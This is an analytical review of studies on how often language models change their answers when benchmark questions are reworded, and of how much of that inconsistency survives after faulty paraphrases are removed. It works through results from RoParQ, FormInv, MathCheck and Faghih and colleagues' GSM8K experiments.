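Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, selected whole questions by how a model answered them. Each multiple-choice question had three wordings, the original and paraphrases by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B answered each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept a question only if Llama was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings. This left 10,274 of 31,610 questions, or 33%. The share kept ranged from 16% for ARC, a science benchmark, to 39% for MathQA.

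The rule can select a question even when rewording has no effect. Suppose Llama has a 95% chance of being right on every attempt, whatever the wording, and its errors are independent. It would then get all eight orders right about 66% of the time, and about two thirds of such questions would enter the benchmark by chance. Real errors probably recur across wordings, which would make this less common. The rule is also more likely to select invalid paraphrases, and the paper reports no human check of them. Both paraphrasers saw the options and the correct answer, which should have prevented some changes in meaning.

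Choi scores consistency by how much a model's accuracy varies across the three wordings of each question. Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of ten models on both general knowledge and mathematics. On general knowledge it scored 2.19, where higher is more consistent, while Mistral-7B scored 2.66 despite being less accurate. Some of Llama's deficit arises because the benchmark contains only questions on which Llama had been inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent on both subjects, but it had written one of the three wordings, which may have helped it.

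### Worst-case rates and ordinary flip rates

None of these worst-case figures can substitute for a flip rate on unselected paraphrases. Converting one into the other would require knowing how many rewordings were tried, how the paraphraser was instructed, and what share of the rewordings that changed the answer were invalid. That share depends on how often the model fails on valid wordings, so no fixed correction would work.

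The single-rewrite rate in *Hallucination-R1* is the closest to an ordinary flip rate, since it gives each question only one try. For GPT-5 it is probably still higher than an ordinary flip rate would be on the same questions, because the paraphraser aimed for difficult wordings and some invalid ones were not filtered out. The worst-of-five rate also reflects repeated tries, and SECA's figures are even further from ordinary use because of its many rounds of selection. Choi's benchmark scores describe a deliberately unusual set of questions. The 33% that passed the selection rule is a better measure of Llama's inconsistency across the original pool, though it includes the effect of reordering the options.

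Individual examples that a person can check are still good evidence that a valid rewording can produce a wrong answer. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a model correctly solved "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" but chose 8 when the question became "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The two questions are equivalent, and the answer to both is 12. However, a search for such cases can't show how common they are.

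## How much inconsistency is left in a mathematics test after its faulty rewordings are removed?

FormInv, Thomas and Thomas's benchmark of reworded theorems, offers one of the few comparisons of inconsistency before and after faulty rewordings are removed. Its published figures imply that 50% to 90% of the inconsistency remained for the four models that allow a like-for-like comparison. These shares come from only 50 theorems. They also depend on a rule that treats a rewording as faulty when most models fail it, which can remove a sound rewording that is hard for every model.

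### True theorems, reworded eight ways

FormInv uses 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, but most of the published results come from a first edition with 50 theorems. Each theorem has a canonical English wording, such as "Is it true that every natural number divides zero?" GPT-4o reworded it in up to eight ways, and nine models, all since superseded, answered TRUE or FALSE to each version. The correct answer is always TRUE because all the theorems are true.

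The computer checked the theorems but not the rewordings. Thomas and Thomas relied on algebra software, fixed templates or human readers for these, depending on the type of rewording. An expert read every rewording that unpacked a definition or changed the mathematical vocabulary, but people read only a 20% sample of the simpler changes in phrasing.

The table shows average failure rates in the 50-theorem edition. The numbers of rewordings follow from the published totals and percentages.

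| Type of rewording | What changes | Rewordings | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 9 | 22.2% |
| Definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 50 | 8.7% |
| Comparison order | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 12 | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary | the same fact in other mathematical terms | 50 | 7.3% |
| Surface | a word becomes a synonym | 50 | 5.3% |
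| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 45 | 5.2% |
| Quantifier | the phrasing of "for every" | 50 | 4.0% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 50 | 4.0% |

Two of the groups are very small. Thomas and Thomas contrast Claude Sonnet 4.6's 16.7% failure rate on comparison order with GPT-4o's 0%, but the difference is two rewordings out of 12.

### Three types of error

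GPT-4o was told to preserve the exact logical content, but it sometimes turned a one-way claim into a two-way one. One theorem states that if a set s lies inside t, and t lies inside u, then s lies inside u. In the rewording, s lies inside u "precisely when" both conditions hold. That is false if s is {1}, t is {2} and u is {1, 2}, because s then lies inside u but not inside t. Even this error is arguable, because the rewording is true if a reader takes t to mean "some set", which can always be s itself.

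The second type of error is a reversed passive. In number theory, "zero divides n" means that n is a multiple of zero, which is true only when n is zero. GPT-4o reworded this as a number "is divided by zero" if and only if it is zero. This describes the division n ÷ 0, which is undefined, and all four models that Thomas and Thomas checked answered FALSE. Not every failure of this kind comes from a faulty rewording. GPT-4o agreed that every natural number divides zero, then denied that zero has every natural number as a divisor.

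GPT-4o also dropped conditions that a theorem needs. One original statement says that |x|² = x² for real numbers. The rewording says only "a number", and Claude answered FALSE because the rule fails for the imaginary number i, where |i|² is 1 and i² is −1. Many readers would assume that "a number" is real, so this rewording is perhaps ambiguous rather than faulty. In a clearer case, the original statement is about structures in which a + b always equals b + a. The rewording lists several other rules of such a structure but omits this one, so the conclusion no longer follows.

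### Before and after the audit

Two annotators checked 30 rewordings and found that seven of the 15 connective ones turned a one-way claim into a two-way one. That is 47%, far above the rates of under 10% that human checks of paraphrases usually find. But the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 73%, and the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). The paper's appendix describes just two faulty connective rewordings among five confirmed errors and lists six more rewordings as borderline, so as many as five of the seven may be borderline.

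Thomas and Thomas report that removing the seven faulty rewordings lowered the connective failure rate from 22.2% to about 11%, or about half the original rate. This result is weaker than it looks because the 11% seems to combine two different sets of rewordings. The 50-theorem edition has nine connective rewordings, so 22.2% means two failures per model and 11% means one. Deleting seven of those nine would leave only two, and a model's failure rate on two rewordings can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some of the 15 rewordings that the annotators checked must have come from the larger edition.

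The effect on the whole test is more informative, but it needs a suitable measure. The first version of the paper by Thomas and Thomas emphasised the share of theorems that a model got right in every wording, which ranged from 50% to 82%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the models' overall accuracy. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 96.4% accuracy would get all six wordings right for about 80% of theorems, and one with 86% accuracy would do so for about 40%.

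The later version therefore introduces the Conditional Inconsistency Rate (CIR), which is the share of theorems answered correctly in canonical wording that a model gets wrong in at least one audited paraphrase. Thomas and Thomas report CIR only after the audit, but we can calculate the earlier rate from their other results. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 48 of the 50 theorems right in canonical wording and 25 right in every wording, so it got the other 23 wrong in at least one paraphrase. After the audit, that number was 19.

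| Model | Right in canonical wording | Flipped before audit | Flipped after audit | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 49 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| o4-mini | 50 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The audit flagged only 11 of the 316 rewordings, so the fall isn't just because each model had fewer chances to fail. The most accurate of the four models, o4-mini, has the lowest surviving share, but one theorem would change that share by 10 points.

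Another result, in the paper's appendix, suggests that much more of the inconsistency survived. Excluding the flagged rewordings changed the average variation in a model's answers by only about half a percentage point, from a typical value of 10%, which would leave around 95% of the variation. The counts in the table imply a much larger fall for every model except DeepSeek R1, so the two results probably refer to different sets of deletions.

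Some of the remaining inconsistency is due to the rewordings. Thomas and Thomas estimate that paraphrase quality explains about 16% of GPT-4o's remaining failures, and a higher proportion for DeepSeek and Claude. One of their examples of a model failure is Sonnet's denial that every natural number has "a modulus of zero when divided by itself", but they note that "modulus" can mean either a remainder or an absolute value, which makes the rewording ambiguous.

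### The flips that remained

All the models got the same 43 of the 50 theorems right in canonical wording, so they can be compared on identical questions. On these, CIR ranged from 4.7% (two theorems) for DeepSeek V3 to 41.9% (18 theorems) for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 54%. CIR is the share of theorems on which a model's answer flips for at least one of about six rewordings. If flips were independent, Haiku's 41.9% would correspond to about 9% per rewording, but flips probably cluster on certain theorems, which would make the true figure somewhat higher.

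Haiku was also less consistent than DeepSeek V3 on the larger edition, but the gap was smaller. On the 84 theorems that every model got right in canonical wording, CIR was 9.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.7% for Haiku. Thomas and Thomas call the larger edition independent, but it includes the original 50 theorems. If the earlier 43 are all among the 84, DeepSeek V3 flipped on six of the other 41 and Haiku on 17. Haiku would then have flipped about three times as often as DeepSeek V3 on the new theorems, compared with nine times as often on the old ones.

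More accurate models tend to have lower CIRs, with a rank correlation of −0.57, though with at most nine models this could be chance. The conference abstract by Thomas and Thomas describes CIR as "largely orthogonal to accuracy", but the full paper corrects this and states that CIR still tracks capability.

To check whether the flips were just sampling noise, Thomas and Thomas recalculated CIR from the eight-reply test described earlier, counting only the systematic flips. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini lack the sampling control this requires, so their rates come from single replies.

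| Model | Replies per wording | CIR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 35.4% | 22.9–50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 18.4% | 8.2–30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 10.6% | 2.1–19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 10.6% | 2.1–21.3% |
| o4-mini | 1 | 10.0% | 2.0–20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8.5% | 2.1–17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8.2% | 2.0–16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8 | 4.0% | 0–10% |

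Including the less reliable flips raises Haiku's rate only to 37.5% and Sonnet's to 12.8%, a difference of one theorem each. Chance therefore explains little of the inconsistency in these two models. Haiku's interval overlaps DeepSeek R1's, although Thomas and Thomas write that it overlaps no other model's. Haiku is clearly less consistent than the other six models, whose order is uncertain.

### Models that lean towards TRUE or FALSE

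A model that says TRUE to everything would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of true statements. So Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems, usually by making a subtle change such as dropping a condition or shifting a boundary by one. Claude reworded the false statements. The table compares how often a rewording changed a correct answer for the true statements and for the false ones.

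| Model | True theorem wrongly denied | False statement wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 14.6% |

Neither model has a simple bias towards TRUE. Thomas and Thomas conclude that rewording mainly makes a model stop answering TRUE to theorems it can otherwise identify as true. But the same pattern would appear if a model tends to answer FALSE to unfamiliar sentences, or if the audit missed some faulty rewordings, because a careless change can easily make a true statement false but will usually leave a false one false. Missed faults can't easily explain why Haiku changes its answers so much more than Sonnet, since both models were given the same rewordings.

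This control covered only the two Claude models, so it doesn't settle the comparison with DeepSeek V3. In an earlier pilot with 25 false statements, DeepSeek V3 labelled eight as true, the most of the eight models. GPT-4o was second with four, and Haiku had two. DeepSeek V3's very low CIR may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer TRUE. This evidence is weak because the 25 statements were versions of only five false claims, and all eight of DeepSeek V3's errors involved two of those claims.

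### Using the models' failures to find bad rewordings

The audit flags a rewording if at least six of the nine models fail it after passing the canonical wording. One model may fail a sound rewording, but a rewording that most models fail is probably wrong. The audit costs under $10 and needs no expert. It flagged all seven connective errors that the annotators had found.

But models also share real weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared their errors more often. A TRUE/FALSE question has only one wrong answer, so it is impossible to tell from the replies alone whether the models spotted a fault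 or all made the same mistake.

How much this matters depends on how many sound rewordings are hard for most models. If each of nine models independently fails a sound rewording 10% of the time, the rule will wrongly flag about one in 16,000 such rewordings. But if a sound rewording is so confusing that each model has an 80% chance of failing it, the rule will flag it about 91% of the time, removing real brittleness from the results.

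Other audits use the models' failures only to choose questions for experts to review. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark of 380 questions, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. They removed only two of the 40 and sent 19 for revision, so they removed at most two of the 20 hardest questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has experts check the questions that its statistical methods flag, and finds that no single method catches every invalid question.

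Thomas and Thomas tested their rule on ten statements from university mathematics. Each statement had one sound rewording and one altered with an "if and only if" claim. Eight models gave usable answers. The rule flagged all eight of the altered rewordings whose truth value no longer matched the key, and none of the sound ones. But with only ten sound rewordings, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 31%. The test also wasn't designed to include sound rewordings that would confuse several models at once, the case where the rule is most likely to fail.

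The rule's other limitation is that it can miss a faulty rewording. In the same test, one altered statement was false, but so was the original, so models that answered FALSE agreed with the key. Thomas and Thomas consider this acceptable because the errors that distort their results are those that make a true theorem false. In tests with numerical answers, though, a faulty rewording can still lead models to the number in the key.

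They also calculate that the rule should catch about 98% of faulty rewordings, because the average model rejected 87.5% of the 11 known ones. The calculation is partly circular, since the audit selected those 11 because most models had failed them. It also assumes that the models' errors are independent.

### Four rewordings in MathCheck

Thomas and Thomas also applied the rule to MathCheck, which contains 129 school-level problems from GSM8K. According to *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo reworded each problem with access to the answer, and three graduate students checked that the mathematical logic was unchanged. A rewording failed if any of the three objected, and the 7% that failed were corrected. Thomas and Thomas list this as a check of fluency only, but it also covered the mathematical logic, so three people looking for faults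 missed any that remain.

With a panel of four models, the rule flagged a rewording if at least three models failed it. It flagged four of the 129 rewordings, or 3.1%. The next table shows how many problems each model got right in both wordings.

| Model | Before, out of 129 | After, out of 125 | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%) | 123 (98.4%) | stays 1st |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%) | 119 (95.2%) | 2nd to 4th |
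| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%) | 121 (96.8%) | 3rd to 2nd |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%) | 120 (96.0%) | 4th to 3rd |

GPT-4o fell in the ranking because it had given the expected answer to three of the four flagged rewordings, while the other models had failed all four. Thomas and Thomas conclude that broken questions had inflated its score. But if the three rewordings were sound, GPT-4o was the only model to answer them correctly, and the audit penalised it for doing so. The rule doesn't distinguish these cases, and on a panel of four it always penalises a model that succeeds alone. The ranking was already fragile, since each model was only one problem ahead of the next.

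The paper describes only two of the four rewordings, and at least one may be valid. In the first, the original problem gives a daily time of 0.5 hours, and the answer is 35. The rewording gives the time as 30 minutes, and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting to hours and got 2,100. If the rewording still made clear that the rate was per hour, all four made the same mistake on a valid question. In the second, three models gave the full distance of a throw (1,200 feet) instead of how far it went past a certain range (200 feet). Thomas and Thomas blame the wordy phrasing, but a careful reader might still have understood it.

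A manual check of 40 rewordings found four different faults, none of which the rule had flagged. One was the "four times more than" problem described earlier. Another gave Alex's weight as "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace". A normal reading of this gives 998, but the answer key has 498. The models still gave the answers in the key, perhaps because they guessed what the writer meant or remembered the original problem.

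The amount of inconsistency left in MathCheck therefore depends heavily on four doubtful deletions. They reduced Sonnet's failures from six to two, leaving 34% of its inconsistency, but GPT-4o's only from seven to six, leaving 88%.

### Rewording by fixed rules

Rewording by fixed rules can prevent many faults, so fewer rewordings have to be deleted afterwards. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) wrote 60 rules, such as changing "if … then" to "whenever", and left all formulas unchanged. Models translated both wordings of each theorem into the formal language Lean, and a separate program tried to prove that the two translations were equivalent.

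The paper reports that GPT-5.4 and three other OpenAI models gave equivalent translations for 19% to 56% of pairs. Most of the inconsistency came from code that failed to compile, meaning that Lean rejected it as malformed. When both translations compiled, they were mostly equivalent. But the reported range doesn't fit the paper's own definition, which counts a pair as consistent only if both translations compile, because that happened in at most 21% of pairs.

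The published compile rates measure the effect of rewording more clearly. In most pairs, the model's translation failed to compile for both wordings. Exactly one of the two translations compiled in about 3% to 11% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of theorems, and in 3% to 4% for GPT-5.4. Repeated requests with identical wording gave identical output, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain these differences. But a changed compile result may reflect an error in the Lean code more than a misinterpretation of the theorem, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the TRUE/FALSE flips in FormInv.

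## Does the surviving share differ between small and frontier models?

The surviving share differs between small and frontier models in the one test that allows a direct comparison. Faghih and colleagues recalculated their GSM8K results after a second language model had screened the paraphrases. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, 51% to 72% of the measured inconsistency remained, compared with 87% to 106% for nine small models with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

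The direction of this difference is probably right, but its size is uncertain because the low rates come from only a few dozen questions. None of these models is still at the frontier (GPT-4.1, for example, came out in 2025).

### A second judge for the paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues randomly drew 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. Their 13 main models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

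GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and, with a small entailment model, filtered them. None of its hints asked for a harder question.

In the human check of about 1,250 pairs, the five annotators agreed with the filters on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 94.6% from MATH-500, but only 92.4% of the 380 pairs from GSM8K. Agreement may be lower on GSM8K because a paraphrase can lose more details from a word problem than from a one-line factual question.

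For GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required a second judge to accept each paraphrase too. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The table shows each model's mismatch rate before and after GPT-5 was added as the second judge, and the surviving share calculated from the two rates. The last column gives the surviving share with GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge instead. The study added two small models, Mistral 7B and Phi-1.5, for this comparison.

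| Model | Before | After adding GPT-5 | Surviving share | Surviving share with GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% | 64% | 86% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 3.29% | 2.82% | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.91% | 71% | 65% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4.78% | 4.17% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 5.67% | 5.14% | 91% | 94% |
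| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6.13% | 5.45% | 89% | 109% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 10.64% | 9.51% | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 11.40% | 10.77% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% | 101% | 91% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% | 106% | 108% |
| Phi-1.5 | 18.31% | 17.71% | 97% | 104% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 22.53% | 101% | 104% |

With GPT-5 as the second judge, the surviving share within the Qwen-3 family falls with each increase in model size, from 106% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest. This is better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison of models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

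### Why less survives in the more consistent models

The formula for the invalid share among flips predicts this pattern even if every model is tested on the same faulty paraphrases. Suppose 2% of paraphrases are invalid (v) and each of these has a 60% chance of flipping the answer (g). Among 1,000 paraphrases, 20 are invalid and cause 12 flips.

A model that flips on 15% of the 980 valid paraphrases (b) adds 147 flips, so invalid paraphrases cause about 8% of its total. A model that flips on only 1% of them adds about 10, so invalid paraphrases cause 55% of its total. Invalid paraphrases cause the same number of flips in both cases, but they make up a larger share for the second model because it flips on far fewer valid paraphrases.

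The formula therefore predicts that removing the faults will lower every model's rate by a similar number of percentage points. Some results fit this well. The rates for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 8B both fell by 1.1 points, which was more than a third of GPT-4.1's rate but only about a tenth of Llama's.

Stronger models may also have a higher g. If a rewording changes "per day" to "per week", a model that reads carefully will answer the new question and be marked wrong against the old answer key, while a weaker model may overlook the change and keep its original answer. A weaker model also has fewer correct answers that a faulty rewording could turn wrong. Qwen-3 0.6B answered 63% of the canonical GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. On the 37% that Qwen missed, a correct answer to a changed question would still be marked wrong, so the result would not flip.

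If g were 90% for the consistent model above and 40% for the inconsistent one, invalid paraphrases would cause 65% of the first model's flips and 5% of the second's. Nobody seems to have measured g by model size. Thomas and Thomas found an 87.5% rejection rate for known faulty rewordings, which suggests that g can be well above 60%, though the way they chose those rewordings probably inflates the rate.

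The formula also describes flips on single paraphrases, whereas the table reports mismatch rates, which compare the canonical answer with the majority answer. One invalid paraphrase among eight will rarely change the majority. Invalid paraphrases affect the mismatch rate only if a question has several of them or the model's answers to it were already almost evenly split. A question could plausibly have several, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the paraphrases and could misread a question the same way each time.

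### How secure the difference is

The low rates are based on very few mismatched questions. GPT-4.1's count fell from 30 to about 19, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 26 to about 13. If all the remaining mismatches were also in the original count, the 95% confidence intervals for the surviving shares would be about 45% to 78% for GPT-4.1 and 32% to 68% for GPT-4.1-mini. These intervals exclude the shares of most small models, but they are too wide to determine whether a strong model's share is closer to a half or three quarters.

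The choice of second judge matters about as much. GPT-4.1's surviving share is 64% with GPT-5 and 86% with GPT-5.4-mini, while GPT-4o's is 72% and 93%. Pooling the models makes the comparison steadier. For the six models with initial rates below 5%, 74% of the combined rate survived GPT-5's screening and 84% survived GPT-5.4-mini's. For the seven that started above 10%, about 99% survived with either judge. The share is therefore higher for the second group with both judges, by about 25 points with GPT-5 and 15 with GPT-5.4-mini.

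Both judges also left fewer paraphrases per question, but this hardly affects a mismatch rate, unlike an any-flip rate. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of wordings, with independent results, the chance of a mismatch between the canonical answer and the majority answer is 34% with nine paraphrases and 37% with five. If the canonical answer also counts towards the majority, the chance falls slightly, from 28% with eight paraphrases to 25% with four. Neither effect is large enough to explain a fall of a third or a half.

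A more serious problem is that the judges probably removed many valid paraphrases. GPT-5 rejected about 14% of all paraphrases and GPT-5.4-mini about 48%, although people had disagreed with the original filters on only 7.6% of pairs. If that figure is roughly right, people would have accepted more than two fifths of the paraphrases GPT-5 deleted and more than four fifths of those GPT-5.4-mini deleted. Some of these may have been awkward but valid wordings that confused the models, and deleting them would remove true brittleness.

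However, GPT-5.4-mini deleted over three times as many paraphrases as GPT-5 and left more of GPT-4.1's inconsistency in place. If indiscriminate deletion had caused the fall in inconsistency, GPT-5.4-mini should have left less. GPT-5 may have been better at finding the faulty paraphrases, though the two results for GPT-4.1 differ by only about seven questions per thousand.

The table gives little evidence that filtering with GPT-5 favours other OpenAI models by removing the wordings they tend to misread. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 didn't fall, while the rate for Qwen-3 32B, from a different company, fell by 29%.

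Sampling noise also affects the comparison, and screening paraphrases can't remove it. In a follow-up study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on identical GSM8K questions. Even with deterministic decoding, 1.0% of its canonical results changed between correct and incorrect. If the majority across paraphrases stays the same, each of these questions is a mismatch in one of the two runs, which adds about half a percentage point to the mismatch rate. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate after GPT-5's screening was only 1.35%, so noise could account for more than a third of it.

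### How much the remaining faults could explain

The human check suggests a limit on how much inconsistency faulty paraphrases could cause. Suppose that all of the 7.6% disagreement on GSM8K came from invalid paraphrases, and that these were spread independently across questions. The chance that a set of 8.44 paraphrases, the average size, contains at least one would be

1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 49%

GPT-4.1 gave mixed results on only 15% of questions. Paraphrase sets with a fault would be more than three times as common, so invalid paraphrases could in principle account for all of its inconsistency. Qwen-3 0.6B gave mixed results on 48% of questions, so invalid paraphrases could account for all of its inconsistency only if almost every faulty set produced mixed results.

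The 49% figure assumes that faults occur independently, and it is an upper bound. Faults probably cluster on certain questions, which would leave more sets clean, and some of the disagreements may have been annotator mistakes. But even if only 1.9% of paraphrases were invalid, rather than 7.6%, about 15% of sets would contain one. Not every faulty paraphrase changes the answer, so this comparison shows only how much inconsistency faults could explain.

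Changes in average accuracy also suggest that faulty paraphrases contribute to the inconsistency. Rewording lowered the average GSM8K accuracy of 12 of the 13 main models by 4.3 to 6.4 points. Qwen-3 0.6B lost 4.4 points and GPT-4.1 lost 4.3, although their accuracies on the canonical wordings were more than 30 points apart. If true brittleness caused most of the loss, one would expect the better model to lose less. A fixed set of faulty paraphrases would lower the accuracy of all reasonably capable models by a similar amount.

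The follow-up by Faghih and colleagues used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether rewordings were equivalent, and the accuracy loss was much smaller. Averaged over the six sizes of Qwen-3, the loss was 2.1 points, compared with 5.4 in the original study. With reasoning mode on, it was 1.3 points instead of 4.9. About 39% and 27% of the original loss therefore remained. The change of judges may not explain the whole difference, because the follow-up kept only questions with at least five valid wordings and so may have excluded those that are hardest to reword.

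Whether faulty paraphrases can explain a strong model's inconsistency also depends on the benchmark. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's result differed from its most common one for an average of 10.2% of each question's wordings, and people disagreed with the filters on 3.1% of pairs. Even if every disagreement was an invalid paraphrase that changed the result, about 70% of the inconsistency would remain. The corresponding figures for TruthfulQA, 7.2% and 2.0%, also leave about 70%. For GSM8K they are 5.3% and 7.6%, so invalid paraphrases could explain all of the inconsistency.

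The surviving share therefore depends on both the model and the test. Much of GPT-4.1's measured inconsistency on GSM8K disappears after filtering because the questions are easy for it and many of the paraphrases are faulty. Most of its inconsistency would probably remain on obscure factual questions, where its answers change more often and the paraphrases have fewer faults.

### Qwen-3 by size and reasoning mode

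Faghih and colleagues also tested each Qwen-3 model with its reasoning mode on, in which it writes out a long chain of steps before answering. The next table gives the mismatch rates under the original filters, with reasoning off and then on.

| Qwen-3 size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% / 28.4% | 21.9% / 20.0% | 17.7% / 12.5% | 23.3% / 11.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% / 13.7% | 23.1% / 17.7% | 11.4% / 7.2% | 11.9% / 1.6% |
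| 4B | 20.3% / 18.8% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 7.3% / 3.0% |
| 8B | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 8.4% / 2.2% |
| 14B | 16.3% / 19.2% | 11.7% / 9.9% | 3.3% / 3.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| 32B | 15.0% / 20.5% | 13.7% / 9.5% | 4.1% / 3.1% | 6.2% / 2.1% |

Larger models were generally more consistent in mathematics, and reasoning improved consistency at every size. Most of the gain from size was reached by 8B, and the 32B model without reasoning was slightly less consistent than the 14B one on three of the four benchmarks. The study didn't recalculate the reasoning results with a second judge, so the share of inconsistency that survives with reasoning on is unknown. The formula predicts a smaller share than with reasoning off, because the inconsistency rates are lower.

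On MATH-500 with reasoning on, the 8B and 32B models each answered every canonical question correctly but got most paraphrases of three questions wrong. Faults in those paraphrases may explain the errors. The models may also have memorised the canonical questions, since the benchmark is public.

On SimpleQA, reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the mismatch rate at four of the six sizes. None of these models answered more than 5% of the canonical questions correctly, so most changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt. Without reasoning, the 0.6B model declined to answer 90% of the canonical questions, which made it look very consistent. With reasoning, it attempted most of them, nearly always wrongly, and its mismatch rate tripled. Llama-3.1 8B also had a low mismatch rate on SimpleQA, just 2.6%, because it declined 96% of the questions.

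The follow-up makes a broader comparison and uses stricter judges. It adds MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. The table shows the any-flip rate, which here means the share of questions a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. Each scaling step compares a model with the next larger one in its family (Qwen-3, Gemma-3 or GPT-4.1).

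| Benchmark | Smaller model → next larger | Qwen-3, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.0% → 16.8% | 25.9% → 19.1% |
| MATH-500 | 27.0% → 18.6% | 27.2% → 20.4% |
| BFCL | 30.1% → 23.5% | 29.5% → 32.3% |
| MMLU | 38.8% → 34.3% | 34.7% → 48.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.6% → 54.4% | 56.0% → 56.1% |

Scale improved consistency most in mathematics and hardly at all on TruthfulQA. Reasoning made the Qwen-3 models much less consistent on MMLU, even though their average accuracy on the canonical wordings fell by only 3 points. These rates were measured after filtering, and there are no matching rates from before it, so the surviving share can't be calculated.

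The paraphrases also still contain some faults. The most consistent of the 21 models on GSM8K failed at least one rewording of 8% of the questions it answered correctly in their canonical wording. But with 97.7% human agreement and about seven wordings per question, up to 15% of the sets could include an invalid paraphrase. Even in this much cleaner test, the model's failures could therefore all come from invalid paraphrases rather than true brittleness.

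Other studies differ on whether larger models are more consistent. Choi found that consistency usually rises with size, though a small model trained specifically on paraphrases could match much larger ones. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that on MMLU larger models lost more accuracy when the wording changed, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and AMEGA, a medical one, larger models tended to lose less.

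*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score how well it followed an instruction. In both model families it compared, rewording the instruction tended to flip the score between failure and success more often for larger models. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. None of these studies compares rates before and after an audit, but where larger models flip more often on valid paraphrases, the formula predicts that a larger share of their inconsistency will survive.

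### Models released in 2026

No published audit appears to give inconsistency rates before and after faulty and ambiguous rewordings are removed for a model released in late 2026. The newest model in the follow-up by Faghih and colleagues is GPT-5.4-Mini. On BFCL, it had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings as the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B, but it was more consistent. Its chance of succeeding on all five wordings of a question was 9.6 points higher, and its chance of succeeding on at least one of the five was 6.8 points lower.

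The earlier rough estimates for *Hallucination-R1* follow the same pattern as the GSM8K results, since invalid rewrites could explain a much larger share of GPT-5's errors than of Qwen2.5-7B's.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) comes closest to an audited test of newer models. Its questions ask whether to attend first to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. In one, a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each of 285 questions once, and two other models judged the results, both accepting 262. The researchers then read 50 and found no changes of meaning, although a sample of that size could miss a fault rate of up to about 6%.

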